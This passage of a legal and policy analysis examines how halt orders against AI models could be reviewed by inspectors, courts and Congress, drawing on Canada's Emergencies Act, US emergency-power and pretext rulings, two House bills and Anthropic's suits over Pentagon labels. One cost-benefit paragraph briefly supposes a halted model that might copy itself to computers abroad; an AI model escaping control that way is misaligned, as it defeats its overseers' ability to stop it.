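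Once an emergency ends, the Act requires a public inquiry, which must report within 360 days. The government chose the commissioner, Justice Paul Rouleau, and wrote his terms of reference. He questioned Trudeau and dozens of other witnesses in public and saw confidential cabinet papers, but the government withheld its legal advice. In February 2023 he reluctantly concluded that the government had met the Act's threshold for declaring an emergency, and he accepted that reasonable people could disagree on the same facts.

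Civil liberties groups had already gone to court. In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that declaring the emergency was unreasonable, and that some of the measures violated the rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable search and seizure. He admitted he might have made the same decision in the ministers' position at the time. The government appealed (Mach, *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act*, 2026), and in January 2026 the appeal judges unanimously agreed with Mosley. They concluded that the government had acted beyond its legal authority (Federal Court of Appeal, *2026 FCA 6*, 2026).

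Rouleau and the judges disagreed largely about how to read the Act's trigger. Rouleau gave the government more room to assess how the protests might develop and whether ordinary police powers would be enough, while the judges held it more closely to the words of the Act. Honest reviewers could disagree in the same way about a phrase such as "imminent catastrophic risk".

The inquiry reported 368 days after the declaration, while Mosley ruled after 708 days and the appeal court after 1,432. The emergency had lasted nine days. Canadians also learned sooner from the inquiry than from the courts how ministers had made the decision and where the police had failed. But the inquiry's timetable has a serious flaw as a model for halt orders. It starts only when the emergency ends, so a government could postpone the inquiry indefinitely by renewing the emergency.

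### More than one reviewer

If Canada had relied on the inquiry alone, its official verdict would have been that the government used the Act lawfully, and a later government could have cited that verdict to justify acting on similar evidence. The public would have waited almost two years for any independent judgment if Canada had relied only on the courts. There is no sign that Rouleau was dishonest or careless, so a better commissioner might not have reached a different result.

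Adding a reviewer makes it more likely that someone will criticize a pretextual order, but also that someone will criticize a justified one. Suppose each reviewer misses half of all pretextual orders and wrongly condemns one justified order in ten. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, a quarter of pretextual orders will get past both, and 19 percent of justified orders will be condemned by at least one. A critical report should therefore bring forward a vote in Congress or force the Secretary to answer in public, but it should not automatically put the model back online.

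Those odds also hold only if the reviewers don't share blind spots. If an inspector general and GAO both worked only from a file the department had put together, they would probably miss the same things. At least one of them should start with the developer's records and test results.

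## What courts can do, and how soon

Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office can only criticize a halt order, but a judge can suspend it. A developer that wins in court after six months may already have lost its customers, but a judge who rules after six days may not yet understand the danger.

### Emergencies and statutory limits

US courts seldom ask whether a national emergency is real. As Diamond explains, they often treat that as a political question for elected officials. They are much more willing to ask whether Congress authorized what the president did in response.

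President Trump, for example, declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from around the world. His lawyers argued that no court could review the declarations. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, without deciding whether the emergencies were real. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in a list of presidential powers. The list does not mention tariffs or duties, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax.

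Three of the six, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, added that Congress would not hand over such a large power in vague language, even in an emergency law. They repeated Jackson's warning that emergency powers tend to kindle emergencies. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case, so the broader argument did not win a majority. The ruling came 324 days after Trump announced the widest of the tariffs.

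A developer could cite this case against an improvised halt, arguing that Congress never clearly gave the Commerce Department power over Americans' access to AI models and that no Secretary had claimed such a power before June 2026. But the case would be much less useful against an order under a halt statute, because Congress would have explicitly authorized halts.

A halt statute would give the developer a different argument, because its trigger would be a legal condition that a judge could enforce. Many emergency laws require only the president's declaration, which leaves a judge little to check. Under a halt statute, a judge could ask whether a risk was "present or impending", much as the D.C. Circuit asked whether a coal plant's closure was an emergency. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, judges have also decided for themselves what such words mean, instead of accepting any reasonable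 reading by the department.

Judges sometimes reject the government's factual claims as well. Diamond cites a Trump-appointed judge who blocked a National Guard deployment in Oregon because the president's determination was "simply untethered to facts", and five courts that blocked a halt to offshore wind construction despite the government's security claims. But it is much harder for a judge to find out what an unfamiliar AI model might do next month than to learn about unrest in a city from police reports and witnesses.

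### Two Supreme Court rulings on pretext

In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Emails and testimony showed he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that a Secretary could lawfully add such a question, but by five votes to four it rejected Ross's explanation as "contrived". Judges normally look only at the record a department compiles, but the Court allowed them to look further after a "strong showing of bad faith".

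A year earlier, in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court had upheld a ban on most travelers from several mainly Muslim countries, also by five to four. As a candidate, Trump had called for a "total and complete shutdown" of Muslims entering the country. The majority considered his statements but asked only whether something other than religious hostility could reasonably explain the ban. It accepted the government's security explanation, partly because several agencies had reviewed how well other countries shared information about travelers. The majority also repudiated *Korematsu*, though Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that it was repeating that decision's logic.

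Legally, a halt order would resemble the census case more than the travel ban case. A Secretary would be acting against an American company under a statute, and the general law on how agencies make decisions would apply. The travel ban was a president's order about foreigners entering the country, an area where courts defer heavily. But the Secretary would also cite a danger to national security, and some judges would give that great weight. The two courts that ruled on the Pentagon's labels for Anthropic disagreed about how much to defer.

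Proving that a halt order was pretextual may not help a developer for long. The Court sent the census decision back to Ross, who could have tried again with a better explanation. He gave up largely because the forms had to be printed. A Secretary who lost a halt case would have no such deadline, and could look for a real flaw in the model and issue a new order.

### Counting the days

The two House bills give a halted developer very different routes to court. Counting from the day it receives the order:

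| Step | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer asks the Secretary to reconsider or hold a hearing | By day 2 | By day 10 |
| Secretary answers | By day 7 | By day 40 |
| Developer can first sue on ordinary grounds | Day 0 | When a final order issues, at the latest day 45 |
| Court must set a schedule | No deadline | 10 days after the lawsuit begins |
| Court must rule | No deadline | No deadline |

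Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, no court may review or suspend a provisional order on ordinary grounds until the Secretary has issued a final one. If she doesn't issue one, the developer never gets that review. For example, she could halt a model, hold a hearing, rule against the developer on day 40 and let the order lapse on day 45. The developer would have lost a month and a half of business without any judge considering whether she had enough evidence.

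A developer that requested a hearing on the first day could still wait up to 37 days. The Secretary could take 30 days to decide, and another seven could pass before the order lapsed or she replaced it with a final one.

The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers only a claim that the section itself, "or the structure or authority of the Secretary", violates the Constitution. A developer that accuses the Secretary of punishing it for its politics is objecting to one order, so the government would argue that its claim has to wait. A judge might read the exception broadly, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to be very clear when it bars constitutional claims. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the exception to claims that an order violates the Constitution.

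Even after a final order, a judge might be unable to help quickly. Judges can normally suspend, or "stay", an order during a lawsuit if the challenger will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act lets a judge grant a stay "only if" the judge determines that the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this requires the judge to decide the case before granting temporary relief meant to protect the developer until the case is decided. The developer would also have to sue in Washington, D.C., and could not go to a court in San Francisco, as Anthropic did.

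The AI Kill Switch Act before the House of Representatives would let a developer petition the D.C. Circuit immediately to review an order, with a deadline of 60 days. A developer that first asks the Secretary to reconsider would probably have to wait for an answer before petitioning, because the court generally turns away petitions filed while an agency is still reconsidering. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The bill sets no test for the judges to apply, so they would probably use the ordinary ones.

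Anthropic took a similar route to challenge one of the Pentagon's labels, filing its petition in the same court on 9 March under a law with the same 60-day limit (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). The judges refused a stay on day 30 and set arguments for day 71 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). They ruled on day 200 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Even on this expedited schedule, a company whose model earns $10 billion a year would lose about $5.5 billion if the model were halted until the ruling.

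A trial judge can be much faster. Judge Lin blocked the government's wider bans on Anthropic 27 days after the president announced them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would usually still be in force on day 27, and she could not have blocked it on ordinary grounds.

### Technical and secret evidence

In arbitrary-and-capricious review, a judge asks whether the Secretary considered the important evidence, gave reasons that fit it and dealt with the obvious alternatives, not whether halting the model was the best decision. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A prediction that a new AI model will help somebody build a weapon would easily qualify.

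The government can still lose a security case under this test. In August 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its designation of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research for drug makers, as a "Chinese military company". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that he found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient. But a dispute over military ties is mainly about the present, and the company's own records may help to resolve it, whereas a halted AI developer would often have to disprove a forecast.

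A company would have an even harder time in court if it could not see the evidence. The government can often show classified material to a judge without showing it to the other side. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation rested on a "core misunderstanding", which the company could easily have cleared up if officials had asked. Anthropic was able to correct it in court because the government filed its whole record publicly. If the government's memo had been secret, Lin might have had no reason to doubt it.

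The FRONTIER Act would help with this at the hearing, where the Secretary would have to hand over everything she relied on, with no stated exception for classified material. It doesn't specify what the developer may see in court. Some secrecy would be reasonable, for example to protect a spy who reported that a foreign army was using the model. But much of the evidence would probably come from tests of the developer's own product, and there is little reason to hide those results from the engineers who have to fix the product.

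### Due process claims

The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something valuable, but the government can act first in a real emergency. Lin found no such urgency in Anthropic's case, partly because the Pentagon controlled when it would start using any new Claude model. She relied on a ruling issued nine days earlier about the sensor maker Hesai, another Chinese company on the Pentagon's list. In that ruling, written by Judge Garcia (2026), a D.C. Circuit panel reversed a decision that had favored the government. As Lin summarized the rule, the government must either show a specific need for haste or, before it applies such a label, warn the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and consider a written reply.

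A Secretary facing a dangerous model could often show a need for haste, so a halt without warning would probably be constitutional. The constitutionality of the long wait for review afterwards is more doubtful. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets the Interior Department shut down a surface mine immediately if it endangers the public. The Court relied on the quick review that followed. The department had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and the mine's operator could then go to court. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary 30 days and keeps the developer out of court for up to 45 days.

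A developer could therefore argue that section 8 is itself unconstitutional, which is the kind of claim the bill allows during a provisional order. The government would reply that a judge needs more time to understand an AI model than a mine, and that Congress set firm limits on the delay. Those arguments may be enough, but it is hard to defend the possibility that an order will lapse without any review.

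### First Amendment claims

To prove retaliation, a developer must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the order would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the order. The government then has to show that it would have issued the order anyway, not merely that it could have.

A halted developer would have a better case than Anthropic in one respect. The government gets extra leeway when it deals with its own employees and contractors, and much of the argument before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was about whether this leeway covered the Pentagon's actions. It would not apply to a halt order, which is plainly an act of government power over a private business.

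But a real flaw in the model would make it much easier for the government to argue that it would have acted anyway. Lin contrasted Anthropic's case with a federal employees' union's 2026 challenge to an executive order. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, found that the order had a legitimate security basis and no retaliatory language, and that hostile remarks in a sheet of talking points were not enough to prove retaliation. A Secretary who kept her anger out of the order might win the same way, unless the developer could show that she had ignored the same flaw in a rival's model.

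A developer might also argue that the model itself is speech. Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect it to protect text people produce with a model, but not to give the model rights of its own. The law is unsettled, because the best-known ruling on software as speech, about an encryption program in the 1990s, is not binding. Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous models and think courts would probably let the government control their release. They expect secrecy rules for AI research to be much harder to defend in court, because the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

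An order to stop running a model would therefore be easier to defend than one that also barred researchers from publishing how they trained it. If judges treated a model's operation as speech, the delay in the FRONTIER Act would become a serious problem. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system partly because it did not guarantee a prompt decision by a judge.

Threats that officials make in private can also violate the First Amendment. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York official had pressured insurers to drop it because of its views. But a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may decide not to sue.

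### Bringing in a judge within a week

Congress could let the Secretary act immediately but require her to persuade a judge within seven days. Surveillance law already works this way. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start wiretapping a suspected spy without a court order but must apply to a special court within seven days. Federal judges can see classified material without a security clearance, but the developer's lawyers would need clearances, which Congress could provide for in advance.

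The surveillance court's record is also the best argument against this idea. The court rejected only a handful of the tens of thousands of applications it received in its first three decades. The government says it revises or withdraws weak applications before the court has to reject them, but judges who hear secret warnings from one side all year may come to trust that side. In a halt case, the developer could at least argue back. The developer's lawyers might still miss a technical mistake if they could not discuss the evidence with an engineer, so some of its engineers should have clearances too. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance when the Pentagon labeled it a risk.

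### A deadline for the ruling

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave the Treasury Secretary an emergency power to put a large, failing financial company into receivership. If the company objects, a judge in Washington has 24 hours to decide. If the judge does not decide in time, the receivership goes ahead automatically. No Treasury Secretary has used this power.

A judge can't learn much about an AI model in 24 hours, so a 14-day deadline for deciding on a stay would be more realistic. Congress would have to decide what happens if the judge misses the deadline. The government would benefit from making the case complicated if the halt continued automatically, while the developer could file more documents than the judge had time to read if it ended automatically. Allowing the judge one short extension, with written reasons, would reduce both problems.

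The most serious objection to faster review is that a judge might restore a model that really is dangerous. Suppose a stay lets a model that earns $10 billion a year run for 30 days while the case continues, which saves the developer about $820 million in revenue. If the feared disaster would cost $20 billion, the stay does more harm than good on average once the chance of disaster in those 30 days exceeds about 4 percent. If the model might kill thousands of people or copy itself to computers abroad, even a much smaller chance would be too high, and an appeal could not undo the damage. After two weeks, a judge may not know whether the chance is 4 percent or 0.04 percent.

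A partial stay would often be safer. The FRONTIER Act already allows a judge to "limit" a final order, for example by letting the model return with its cybersecurity functions blocked. Congress could also delay any stay by 48 hours so that the government could appeal before the model came back online. A judge could also refuse a stay but rule on the whole case within 60 days instead of 200.

### A heavier burden at each renewal

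The FRONTIER Act never raises the standard of evidence, however often the Secretary renews an order. Congress could accept "adequate evidence" for the first 45 days, require a final order to rest on evidence that the danger is more likely real than not, and require clear and convincing evidence after the first renewal. Judges could also assess the evidence for themselves at later renewals, with less deference to the Secretary. One lawsuit should cover all the renewals. Otherwise the order before the court could expire every 90 days, and the developer might have to keep updating its case.

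A danger does not shrink just because an order gets older. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in January can still do so in October. New evidence may also stop arriving once the model is offline, because it can't cause any more incidents. But the department could keep testing it in a laboratory, and after six months it should know much more than on the first day. If the developer refused to allow those tests, the burden of proof should not change. The standard should also apply to whether the danger exists, not to whether disaster is likely. A 5 percent chance of a catastrophe could justify a halt, and the Secretary might have very good evidence that the chance is that high.

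### Paying for wrongful halts

A developer that won its case would get its model back but probably wouldn't be compensated for its losses. Lawsuits of this kind don't usually lead to damages, and neither bill provides for compensation. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property, but courts have often refused it when officials temporarily stopped a business for safety reasons. Most businesses that sought compensation for closures during the COVID-19 pandemic lost. Canada's Emergencies Act, by contrast, gives people harmed by emergency measures a right to reasonable compensation.

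Compensation would also give a judge a reason to examine a short halt after it ended. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse on day 45, the developer could still sue for its losses, and the Secretary would have to defend her evidence. Congress would first have to exempt compensation claims from the FRONTIER Act's ban on reviewing provisional orders.

But a Secretary who feared a billion-dollar compensation bill might hesitate to stop a dangerous model. A successful halt can also look like a mistake afterwards, because the disaster never happens. And a developer that expected full repayment would have less reason to make its model safe. Congress could reduce these risks by paying only when the Secretary lacked adequate evidence at the time or acted on a pretext, and by covering costs such as refunds and wages but not lost profits.

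It would also matter who paid, because court judgments against the United States usually come out of a central fund, and a department may hardly notice them. A law that took effect in 2003 requires departments to repay that fund for awards in employment discrimination cases. A similar rule for halts would make the department bear the cost, though a cap would be sensible, because a large award could use up the money the department needed to test the next model.
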